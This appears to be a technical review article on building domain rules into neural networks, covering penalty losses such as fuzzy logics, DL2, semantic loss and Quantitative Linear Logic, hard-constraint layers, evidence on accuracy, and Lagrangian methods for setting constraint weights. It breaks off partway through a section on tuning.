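# Constrained machine learning with explicit domain rules: methods, costs and evidence of reliability

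## What it means to constrain a learned model

Constrained machine learning builds known rules from a model's field of use into a model that otherwise learns from data. For example, a traffic light cannot show red and green together, the output of a group of generators must match demand, and a patient's ten-year risk of a disease cannot be lower than the five-year risk. An ordinary model can learn these rules only from examples, and often fails to. Constrained methods express them explicitly as formulas, equations or limits, and apply them during training, in the model's design or when the model is used. Most of the research concerns neural networks, and much of the interest comes from driving, medicine and engineering, where a single absurd output can do damage.

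### Training, and what it leaves out

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ. It turns an input, such as a camera frame or a patient's record, into one or more outputs. Training requires examples with known answers and a loss function, which scores how far the outputs for an example lie from the right answer. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022), in *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, reduce the procedure to its bones: given data and a network structure, find parameters that make the loss small. The usual way to find them is gradient descent. A program computes how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

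θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here L is the average loss over the training examples, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times.

The training loop contains no domain rules. Take a detector that looks at a traffic light and gives each possible label a probability between 0 and 1, predicting every label whose probability exceeds 0.5. For one frame in which the light is red, it gives red 0.8 and green 0.6, so it predicts that both lamps are lit, which is impossible. The standard loss for labels of this kind, cross-entropy, adds one term per label, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Here the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 1.14. If the detector had given red 0.4 and green 0.2, it would have predicted that no lamp was lit, which is wrong but possible. The loss would be −ln 0.4 − ln 0.8, which is the same. Training penalises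 both predictions equally because the loss scores each label separately and has no term relating them.

Detectors trained without domain rules can break them often. For *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) used 22 driving videos in which each road user or traffic light has a box around it and labels from a set of 41. They wrote 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together and trained six video-recognition networks without them. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. One network outscored another at detection but still broke the rules more often. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which one of these networks correctly labels a traffic light as red in one frame, then labels the same light as both red and green in the next.

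Such figures are less surprising given how small error rates compound across many labels. If a detector gets each of 41 labels right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 41 right in about 29% of cases. Not every error breaks a rule, but a detector that predicts this many labels has many chances to break one.

The same 2023 paper also trained models to predict the risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. It used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, on people aged 40 or over who did not have diabetes at the start. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than the risk over a shorter one. Yet for over 99% of patients, neural networks and XGBoost (a widely used method based on decision trees) gave at least one longer period a lower risk than a shorter one. Logistic regression and random forests, which are simpler methods,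 did so for about 20%. Random forests had the fewest violations but also the worst accuracy at the five-year mark. The violations arose because a separate classifier predicted the risk for each period, with no constraint linking the ten predictions.

### Constraints and the feasible set

A constraint is an explicit condition that a model's outputs or behaviour should meet. Outputs that satisfy all the constraints are feasible, and together they make up the feasible set. The two lamps have four combinations, three of them feasible: red alone, green alone and neither. In ROAD-R, 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the 243 rules leave only 4,985,868 of them feasible, roughly one in 440,000.

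A feasible set of numerical outputs can be described geometrically. Suppose three generators must together supply exactly 100 megawatts, but a network outputs 50, 40 and 25, which add up to 115. If the three outputs p₁, p₂ and p₃ are coordinates in space, the feasible set is the plane p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 100, and the network's output lies off it. The plane contains infinitely many points, and the equation does not determine which one should replace the network's output. The surplus 15 megawatts could be taken from one generator or split among all three.

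The 100 in this example is the current demand, so the plane moves when demand changes. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes constraints like this one, whose feasible set depends on the input, from those with a fixed set, such as the mechanical limits of a motor. A method that prepares its feasible set once, in advance, may not work when the set changes with the input.

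Constraints come in several forms:

- Logical rules connect labels by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Every shark is a fish; no shark is a trout.
- Equations and inequalities restrict numbers, like the total of 100 megawatts or a top speed for a robot arm.
- Properties such as monotonicity relate the outputs for different inputs. If raising one input must never lower the output, it takes two inputs to expose a violation.
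- Rules over time restrict sequences. A signal that jumps from green to red without amber is at fault even if every single frame is a permitted one.

The boundaries are not sharp, because the type of constraint can depend on how the model is set up. If one network outputs all ten diabetes risks together, the rule "risk must rise" is a chain of inequalities within a single output. If the number of years is an input instead, the rule is a monotonicity property of the whole function and requires different methods.

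### One output, an average, or every input

Two constraints with the same wording can differ in what they cover. Some apply to an average over the data. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), for example, trains a classifier under the condition that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. No single prediction can meet or break that condition. Limits on how differently a model treats two groups of people often apply to averages too.

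Limiting a model's average error is a weak safety guarantee because individual cases can still exceed the limit. Suppose a model must keep two kinds of error at or below 10 units each. If the errors are 0 and 20 for half the patients and 20 and 0 for the other half, both averages are exactly 10 and both constraints hold, yet every patient has one error above the limit. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in general form and instead trains models under pointwise constraints, which must hold for each case individually. The goal is zero probability of a violation under the distribution that produces the data. A finite sample cannot guarantee this, so the paper defines learnability as finding, with high probability, a model that meets the constraint on all but a small fraction of cases.

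Even a perfect pointwise result of this kind doesn't cover inputs that the data distribution never produces, and a malicious or unlucky input may be one of those. Formal verification covers such inputs within a stated region by proving mathematically that a trained network satisfies a property for every input in that region. In *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues also distinguish properties that hold around specific inputs in a dataset from properties that hold for any input. They note that existing verification methods do not scale to very deep networks.

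### Soft and hard constraints

Training encourages a model to satisfy a soft constraint, but the finished model can still violate it. A hard constraint is one the model cannot violate because of how it is built. The terms describe how a rule is enforced, regardless of its importance. Engineers often use soft constraints even for vital requirements, because adding a term to the loss is easy.

Ramirez and his co-authors object to that habit when the term's weight is fixed. They argue that a solution that violates a requirement is inadmissible, however well it does otherwise, but that training can accept violations in exchange for gains elsewhere once the requirement is one term in a weighted sum. Their example is a language model that must give no unsafe responses but ends up giving a few in return for slightly more helpful ones. They accept penalties for preferences. *Challenges, Opportunities,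 and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it.

A hard constraint can exclude correct outputs if its rule is badly worded. The ROAD-R team kept a rule only if every labelled box in the dataset satisfied it. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which is sound advice but doesn't describe how pedestrians always behave. As a hard constraint, it would stop a detector from reporting a pedestrian who was crossing elsewhere, whom the car most needs to notice. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

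### Where a rule can enter

The most common way to constrain a learned model is to add a penalty for rule violations to the training loss. Gradient descent then reduces violations along with the ordinary error, and the rule adds no extra step when the trained network runs. This is a soft constraint because, as Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++*, penalising violations in training does not guarantee that the network will follow the rule in use.

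A rule can also be built into the architecture so that no setting of the parameters can break it. Most classifiers already do this in a small way. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) lists common components that limit outputs, including the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

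Richer rules may need a special output layer that turns an infeasible output into a feasible one. A projection layer, for instance, picks the nearest feasible output. *Pinet* (2025) places such a layer on top of an ordinary network, and distinguishes the constraints, which prescribe required behaviour, from the objective, which prescribes desired behaviour. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn that a correction added only after training may give needlessly poor results, and train the network and layer together.

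The remaining place to apply rules is a filter that checks the trained model's output during use and blocks or replaces whatever breaks a rule. Researchers call a filter on an agent's actions a shield. A filter suits a company that has bought a model it cannot inspect or retrain. However, it doesn't change the model, which keeps making the same mistakes. Filters can be combined with other methods, and the ROAD-R experiments include networks with both a penalty in training and a correction of the output.

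Dash and colleagues also include changes to the input data as a way to introduce domain knowledge, for example adding a feature that records whether a molecule contains three fused benzene rings. Such a feature gives the model information but does not rule out any output.

### From inserted rules to guaranteed compliance

The problem of soft enforcement is older than deep learning. In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr (1987) observed that the penalty method, which was popular at the time, did not guarantee that a neural network would satisfy its constraints, especially when there were several. They proposed multipliers, which are penalty weights that the procedure adjusts in response to violations.

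Another line of work built the network from the rules. Around 1990, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) translated if-then rules into a network with a unit for each conclusion and a connection for each condition. Connections for required conditions received a weight of 3, and those for forbidden conditions −3. For the rule "A if B and C", any threshold between 3 and 6 then turns on the unit for A only when B and C are both present. In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik used KBANN with roughly correct rules from biology textbooks to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts sections out of a gene's message. With 100 training examples or fewer, the network built from the rules made less than half as many errors as one that started from random weights. With plentiful data, it did slightly worse,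 with an error rate of 6.4% against 5.5% for the network that started from random weights.

KBANN did not enforce its rules. The designers froze a few definitions, but training could alter the rest. Mooney and Shavlik (2021) recall in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that training could push a condition's weight towards zero, in effect deleting it. The purpose was to let data correct expert rules that were only approximately right.

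Researchers soon tried both soft and hard versions of the monotonicity rule. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996) added a measure of monotonicity error to the training objective and improved predictions in credit and medical tasks. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill then designed a network whose structure guarantees monotonicity. On 196 corporate bonds, with ratings coded from 1 to 16, its best version had a test error of 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. The rule helped by preventing overfitting to the small training set.

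Mooney and Shavlik concede that the rule-refinement research of the 1990s never had the lasting influence of some other work of its time. Interest returned with deep learning, and in 2022 *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz) surveyed the methods, sorting them by the richness of the logic they accept and by their designers' aims. Those aims were better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance with the rules. A method can meet one aim without meeting another. KBANN helped networks learn from less data but did not guarantee compliance, while a filter can guarantee compliance without reducing the training data needed. The survey also records that early systems mostly used rules linking features of the input to a class, because researchers had hand-built classifiers full of such rules, whereas later systems mostly restrict which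 outputs can occur together.

The field has since grown well beyond one short survey. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers combinations of neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning from 2020 to mid-2026. They drew comparable evidence from 152 papers. Recurring trade-offs in the survey include added computation and the limited scope of guarantees.

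A fair comparison of methods therefore needs three measures. The first is the violation rate, the share of a model's outputs that break at least one constraint. This rate counts trivial and dangerous breaches equally, and a model can achieve a rate of zero while doing its task badly. For example, a controller that always assigns 100, 0 and 0 megawatts to the three generators always meets a required total of 100. The second measure, accuracy on the original task, helps detect such models. The third is the time and labour a method adds, including extra computing time in training, the delay to each output in use, and the work of writing the rules by hand (243 of them for ROAD-R).

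## Turning logical rules into a training penalty

Cross-entropy gave the same loss, 1.14, to a detector that saw red at 0.8 and green at 0.6 and to one that saw them at 0.4 and 0.2, although only the first output is impossible. A rule penalty breaks the tie by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + w × rule loss

Here w is the penalty weight, and the rule loss grows as the output moves away from "not both red and green".

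Gradient descent needs a loss that falls slightly when the output improves slightly. A rule loss of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise is therefore useless for training. If either probability moves slightly away from 0.8 or 0.6, the detector still predicts both lamps, so the loss stays at 1 and its gradient is zero. A differentiable logic can turn any formula into a suitable loss. It assigns a number to each elementary statement and an arithmetic operation to each "and", "or" and "not", and a program then evaluates the formula, starting with the innermost parts.

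### Fuzzy logics

Logicians have studied truth values between false and true for about a century, starting with Łukasiewicz and Gödel. In a fuzzy logic, truth values run from 0 to 1, so a network's probability for a label can serve as the truth value of that label. If A has the value a, "not A" gets 1 − a. The logics differ in how they compute "A and B":

- Gödel: min(a, b)
- Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1)
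- Product: a × b

All of them match the ordinary truth table when a and b are 0 or 1. Rewriting "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" then gives max(a, b), min(1, a + b) and a + b − ab, respectively.

For the traffic light, "red and green" has the value 0.6 under Gödel, 0.4 under Łukasiewicz and 0.48 under product logic. The rule "not both" therefore scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.52. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a loss. (Textbook Gödel and product logic have a harsher "not", which is 1 for a statement with the value 0 and 0 for everything else. That jump has no useful gradient, hence the 1 − a here.)

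### DL2

Many rules concern quantities such as megawatts rather than truth values. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) starts from comparisons between quantities. The statement "a ≤ b" has the loss max(a − b, 0), the amount by which it fails. DL2 adds the losses of two statements joined by "and". It multiplies them for "or", because a product is zero if any factor is zero. It has no operation for "not", so it first rewrites the formula, turning "not (A and B)" into "not A, or not B" and "not (a ≤ b)" into "b < a".

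An equation is equivalent to a pair of inequalities, so its loss is the difference between its two sides. If three generators produce a total of 115 megawatts and demand is 100, the loss is 15. For the traffic light, a lamp counts as off when its probability is at most 0.5, so the rule is "red is at most 0.5, or green is at most 0.5". With red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, the loss is the product of the amounts by which they exceed 0.5, which is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.03.

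Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. They also gave an example in which training with a Łukasiewicz-style loss stalls. Suppose two outputs should both be 1 and both are now 0.2. The Łukasiewicz value of "both" is max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0. It stays at 0 after any small change to the outputs, so the gradient is zero even though the formula is false. The DL2 loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and gradient descent on it raises both outputs.

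### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, took a different route. They treat the network's outputs as independent probabilities and ask how likely a random draw from them would be to obey the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

semantic loss = −ln Σ (probability of each assignment that satisfies the rule)

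The traffic light has three permitted assignments. Red alone has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, green alone 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and neither 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These probabilities add up to 0.52, so the loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. For the detector that gives red 0.4 and green 0.2, the probability of a permitted assignment is 0.92 and the loss is only 0.08. With a penalty weight of 1, the two detectors' totals, previously tied at 1.14, become 1.79 and 1.22.

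Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss, and rules about separate sets of labels must have losses that add up. They proved that only this function, up to a constant factor, meets every requirement. An ordinary label is therefore a special case of a rule. For the formula "red", the semantic loss is −ln 0.8, the usual cross-entropy term. Two lamps have only four assignments, but each further label doubles that number, so larger formulas need a compiled circuit to compute the sum.

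### Which output gets the push

The gradients of these losses differ more than their values do. The last two columns of the table give the derivative of each loss with respect to each output. A larger derivative means that training lowers that output more strongly.

| Scheme | Rule loss at red 0.8, green 0.6 | Push on red | Push on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
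| Product | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DL2 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Semantic loss | −ln 0.52 = 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.54 |

Gödel logic pushes down only the smaller output. Łukasiewicz logic pushes both down equally until their sum reaches 1. Product logic and semantic loss both push the outputs down in a ratio of 3 to 4, but the logarithm in semantic loss makes its gradient much steeper for severe violations. If both outputs were 0.99, the gradient for each would be 0.99 under product logic and about 50 under semantic loss.

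Every scheme except Łukasiewicz pushes down hardest on the label with the lower score. That helps here because the light is red. If the detector had given red 0.6 and green 0.8, the same penalties would have pushed down hardest on the correct label, and only the labelled examples could have raised its score again.

Training can also reduce the penalty for breaking an "if … then" rule by making the model less confident in the "if" part. "Every shark is a fish" means "not a shark, or a fish". If the model scores shark at 0.9 and fish at 0.3, the product-logic loss is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Training reduces this loss partly by raising the fish score and partly by lowering the shark score.

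A rule also doesn't determine which of the permitted outputs is right. A detector that always reports no lamp has a semantic loss of zero. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, object that such a loss teaches a model to satisfy a constraint without learning it. They replace it with the distance to a uniform distribution over all permitted outputs. In one test, the rule was "exactly one of A and B", and the model began certain of one permitted answer. It stayed certain of that answer when trained with semantic loss, while their losses spread the probability evenly over both answers. An even spread suits a model that should be able to generate every valid output, but it would pull a traffic-light detector towards a probability of one third for each permitted state, even when the camera image showed which state was correct.

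### When the wording changes the loss

Two ways of writing the same rule can produce different penalties. "A or A" means the same as "A", but if A has the value 0.5, product logic gives "A or A" the value 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, and Łukasiewicz logic gives it 1, or completely true. Of these three logics, only Gödel logic gives 0.5. DL2 has the same weakness, because repeating a condition with "and" doubles its loss and repeating it with "or" squares it. Semantic loss depends only on which assignments a formula permits, so "A or A" and "A" both have the loss −ln 0.5.

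A long list of rules may well contain accidental overlaps like "A or A", and each overlap changes how much a rule counts. The way a rule is written can even remove the training signal. Xu and colleagues tried two encodings of "exactly one of these ten digits" in a Łukasiewicz-style logic. One gave the constant value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could guide training.

For example, the rule "exactly one digit" can be written as "at least one digit, and no two together". Softmax makes the ten outputs add up to 1, so "at least one" has the value min(1, sum) = 1. "No two together" also has the value 1 for every pair, because no two outputs add up to more than 1. A network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 therefore gets a perfect score on the rule, even though it favours no digit. Its semantic loss is −ln(10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), or about 0.95, and falls to zero only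 as the probability of a single digit approaches 1.

### A theorem about "and"

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, encountered the gradient problem in robotics, where a score for how well a robot meets its specification can serve as the reward in learning. The traditional score for "and" is the minimum of the individual scores. If a robot has several tasks and improves at one that is not its worst, the combined score does not change, so the learning algorithm gets no signal of the improvement. They called this the shadowing problem and called for a score for "and" that responds to every input.

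Such an operation has to give something up. Write a ∘ b for "a and b". Three properties look desirable:

- Idempotent: a ∘ a = a, so repeating a statement changes nothing.
- Associative: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c), so brackets don't matter.
- Strictly responsive: raising either input raises the result.

No binary operation on the real numbers is associative, idempotent and strictly responsive to both inputs. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave the reason in a short remark, and the full proof follows. Let a and b be different numbers, and let c = a ∘ b. Associativity and idempotency give a ∘ c = a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b = c. Idempotency also gives c ∘ c = c. So a ∘ c = c ∘ c, and strict responsiveness to the left input requires a = c. The same argument from the right gives b = c, so a = b, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

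Each familiar way to compute "and" lacks one property. The minimum ignores the larger input, multiplication turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.25, and averaging in pairs gives a result that depends on how the inputs are grouped. Varnai and Dimarogonas chose to drop associativity. Their "and" combines the whole list of conditions at once, and nesting the same conditions differently can change the score.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

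A scheme from 2026 keeps associativity and drops idempotency. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, let values range over the whole real line, with lower numbers truer and anything at or below zero counting as satisfied. "Not" flips the sign. The other two operations are

a and b = (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

a or b = −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

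This function, log-sum-exp, is common in machine learning as a smooth approximation of the maximum. As the hardness p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values (the worse violation) and "or" approaches the smaller.

For the traffic light, the natural inputs are logits, the numbers a network computes before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities. A logit is positive when the probability exceeds 0.5. Red's probability of 0.8 gives a logit of ln 4 = 1.39, and green's 0.6 gives ln 1.5 = 0.41. These logits are the degrees to which "red is off" and "green is off" fail. At hardness 1, "red is off or green is off" has the value −ln(1/4 + 1/1.5) = 0.09, which is positive, so the rule is broken. The pushes on the two logits are 0.27 for red and 0.73 for green.

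At hardness 5, which the experiments used, the value is 0.40, almost equal to the smaller logit. Red then receives less than 1% of the gradient, though never zero. A lower hardness divides the gradient more evenly between the two outputs but distorts the rule. At hardness 1, two lamps with probability 0.62 each give a value of −0.20, which counts as satisfying the rule even though the detector predicts both lamps. The proof that a value of zero or less means the rule is satisfied holds only in the limit of infinite hardness.

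The scheme loses little. Repeating a statement shifts its value by (ln 2)/p, whatever the value was. The name comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In linear logic, a statement is a resource that a proof cannot freely copy or discard, so "A and A" need not equal "A".

### What rules add when labels are few

The early case for rule penalties was that they let a network learn from unlabelled data. A rule such as "exactly one class" applies to every image, so the penalty provides a training signal even for images without a label, where cross-entropy provides none. Xu and colleagues hid all but a few training labels and compared the same network with and without semantic loss.

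| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy without semantic loss | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | all | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 91.0% | 90.9% |

The gains disappear once every image has a label. In the same study, an older penalty that rewards confident predictions without using a formula reached 96.3% on MNIST with 100 labels. Most of the improvement there therefore came from making the network's predictions on unlabelled images more confident, rather than from the logical rule.

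Fischer and colleagues found a smaller gain on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups such as people and trees. Their rule required the total probability of each group to be close to 0 or close to 1. With labels on a fifth of the images, the rule raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%, and the share of outputs that satisfied it from 74.8% to 90.9%. Another test used no labels. A network had to predict the distance from one node of a small graph to every other node, and was trained only to satisfy a formula stating that the starting node is at distance 0, neighbours differ by at most 1, and every other node has a neighbour one step closer. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct distances, but few rules come as close to defining the answer as this formula does. Each pass through the data took about twice as long with rules about the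 training examples, and about ten times as long when the program also searched for nearby inputs that broke the rule.

### When labels or pretrained models are plentiful

Pretraining provides some of the same gains as rules, so rules add less to a pretrained model. Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, built Łukasiewicz-style rules into the units of a network instead of its loss. One rule told a question-answering model to match related words in the question and the passage. With 10% of the training data, this rule raised the score from 57.5 to 61.5. Adding ELMo, an early pretrained text encoder, raised the score to 71.8 without any rule, and the rule added only 1.2 points to that. With ELMo and all the data, the rule added 0.2 points. On another task, a rule with many known exceptions helped when data were scarce but had no effect when they were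 plentiful.

Newer tests with full labels also found that penalties meant to improve compliance with a rule did not lead to better predictions. Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers with seven differentiable logics, under the rule that small changes to an image must not change the answer. Accuracy was 97.6% without the rule and between 96.1% and 97.7% with it. On pictures of dice, where a rule forbids opposite faces from appearing together, the differences in accuracy were within the variation between runs.

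In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) model labels jointly by predicting them one after another, each based on those before it. They report that such a model can often learn the constraints from examples without being given them. They also warn that penalising an invalid guess on unlabelled data can lower the probability of the correct sequence if both begin with the same labels. Their loss therefore does not penalise opening labels that an invalid guess shares with the model's valid guesses.

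Rules can still improve a large pretrained model considerably if they contain information it lacks. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (2026) starts from MedSAM, a pretrained model that outlines structures in medical images. Prompted with boxes, MedSAM achieved an average overlap of 47.7% with the true outlines. Fine-tuning on incomplete labels raised this to 78.3%, and fine-tuning with logical rules raised it to 87.5%, slightly above one model trained on complete outlines (87.1%). The rules that mattered most concerned borders and scribbles drawn by annotators, so they were a way to use cheap, partial labels rather than general knowledge about anatomy.

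Language models can now write the formulas too, though not always correctly. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tests machine-written rules with semantic loss. Formulas that permitted too much did far less harm than other faulty ones. On a task based on the game Warcraft, overly permissive formulas from two models still improved the consistency of the outputs, by 0.08 and 0.01. A rule that is too loose gives a weaker signal, but it doesn't push the network away from correct answers.

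### Why a low penalty guarantees nothing on a new input

A model can have a low average penalty and still violate the rule, even on its training data. When a detector predicts both lamps, both probabilities exceed 0.5, so the semantic loss is at least −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. An average loss of 0.01 is therefore compatible with violations in about 3% of frames. A lower loss also does not always mean a more acceptable output, because the loss is computed from the probabilities, while the rule applies to the labels produced by thresholding them at 0.5. Probabilities of 0.99 for red and 0.4 for green give a permitted prediction with a loss of 0.50, while 0.51 for each lamp gives a forbidden one with a loss of only 0.30.

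A training penalty of zero does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the rule on a new input. Training adjusts the parameters until the penalty is small on the training inputs. The same parameters determine the network's output for an unfamiliar frame, such as a signal in fog, but the loss did not include that output. DL2's theorem that zero loss means satisfaction applies only to the input on which the loss is evaluated. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, add that the theorem has little practical use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in real training. They prove a graded version for their own logic, in which the loss corresponds to the degree to which a formula is provable. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound connecting a particular loss value to compliance with the original yes-or-no rule.

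Both DL2 and the newer logic search for violations near each training example, so training also covers inputs around the examples. But the search can miss violations, and formal verification often fails on networks where such a search found none.

Xu and colleagues measured how often a network still breaks a rule on unseen examples after training with semantic loss. They trained a small network to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid, with a rule that the marked edges must form a valid path. Adding semantic loss raised the share of test outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 29%. Even with semantic loss, 30% of outputs broke the rule the network had been trained on.

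## Setting the weight of a constraint during training

With a penalty weight of 1, the semantic loss separated the two traffic-light outputs that cross-entropy had scored equally. In a real training run, nobody knows beforehand which weight will reduce violations to an acceptable level, so engineers usually try several. Alternatively, they can specify the acceptable level and have the training procedure adjust the weight until the model meets it.

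Let f(θ) be the ordinary loss, g(θ) the quantity that a requirement limits, and b the limit. The two formulations are:

fixed weight: minimise f(θ) + w × g(θ)

constrained problem: minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ b

The limit b does not appear in the first line, so an engineer who must keep a model's memory use below b has to find, by trial, a weight w that does so.

If f and g are both convex (bowl-shaped), some weight makes the two formulations agree. For example, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1. The penalised version, (x − 2)² + wx, has its minimum at x = 2 − w/2, so a weight of 2 gives the right answer. A weight of 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 3 gives x = 0.5, which is lower than necessary. The right weight is called the Lagrange multiplier. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so there may be no right weight.

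### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Since cos x falls as x rises, the answer is the largest permitted x, which is 0.524, where cos x is 0.866.

The penalised version is cos x + w sin x. It equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2, with a single peak between them. Its minimum is therefore always at an end, at π/2 if w is below 1 and at 0 if w is above 1. The point π/2 breaks the limit, since sin x = 1 there, while 0 satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. Using the problem's Lagrange multiplier, 0.577, as the fixed weight puts the peak at the correct solution, x = 0.524, so the penalised objective is worst there.

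The reason is the shape of the trade-off curve. Plotting each x as the point (cos x, sin x) gives a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin as long as it touches the curve. Because the arc bulges away from the origin, the last point of contact is always one of its ends. If the arc curved towards the origin instead, the last point of contact would lie between the ends, at a different place for each weight. An engineer would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out which way a network's trade-off curve bends near the limit.

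The example works only because the penalty applies to sin x itself, even when sin x is below 0.5. A penalty on the excess alone, w × max(0, sin x − 0.5), puts the minimum exactly at the limit, x = 0.524, for every w above 1.73, but nobody knows that threshold in advance either. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such classical penalties from their criticism, and the DL2 loss, which is zero whenever its formula holds, has the same form. Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother but always leaves a small violation. With a weight of 10, the minimum is at sin x = 0.53.

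### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weight by a multiplier λ, which usually starts at zero. Each training step makes two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ (g(θ) − b))

θ ← θ − η (∇f(θ) + λ ∇g(θ))

The first line raises the multiplier in proportion to the violation and lowers it when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. With a multiplier step size η_λ of 0.01, a violation of 0.2 adds 0.002 to the multiplier per step. The second line is gradient descent on a penalised loss, with λ as the current penalty weight. Setting η_λ to zero gives a fixed penalty. For an equality constraint, the first line omits the max because the multiplier may need to be negative.

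These plain updates can oscillate. In the cosine example, the multiplier grows while sin x exceeds 0.5. By the time x falls back to 0.524, the multiplier is too large and pushes x past the answer. Sin x is then below 0.5, so the multiplier shrinks, but too late to stop x from overshooting again. The oscillations don't die out, because 0.524 is the top of a hump and any small deviation grows. In the experiments of Ramirez and colleagues, plain updates either circled the answer or got stuck at an end of the interval.

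Proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard technique in engineering, damps the swings by adding a term for the current violation:

weight in use = λ + κ (g(θ) − b)

The multiplier λ accumulates past violations, while the κ term responds at once, so the weight starts to fall as soon as the violation shrinks. The augmented Lagrangian method has the same effect because it adds (κ/2)(g(θ) − b)² to the objective, and the gradient of that term, κ(g(θ) − b)∇g(θ), is what the PI term contributes. In the cosine example, the second derivative at x = 0.524 is −1.15 without the extra term and −1.15 + 0.75κ with it, so any κ above 1.54 turns the local maximum there into a local minimum. With κ = 12, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x for every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

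Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) proved in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method are equivalent when training takes a single gradient step per multiplier update, as is common in deep learning. In other settings, they recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian because PI control may miss some valid solutions. Both methods require choosing an additional number, κ.

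### How much tuning each approach needs

Ramirez and colleagues compared the effort of tuning a fixed weight with that of tuning a multiplier step size, using their classifier whose average predicted probability of one class must be at least 70%. It is a linear model trained on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, so it has to give up some accuracy to meet the constraint. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, for both the weight and the step size.

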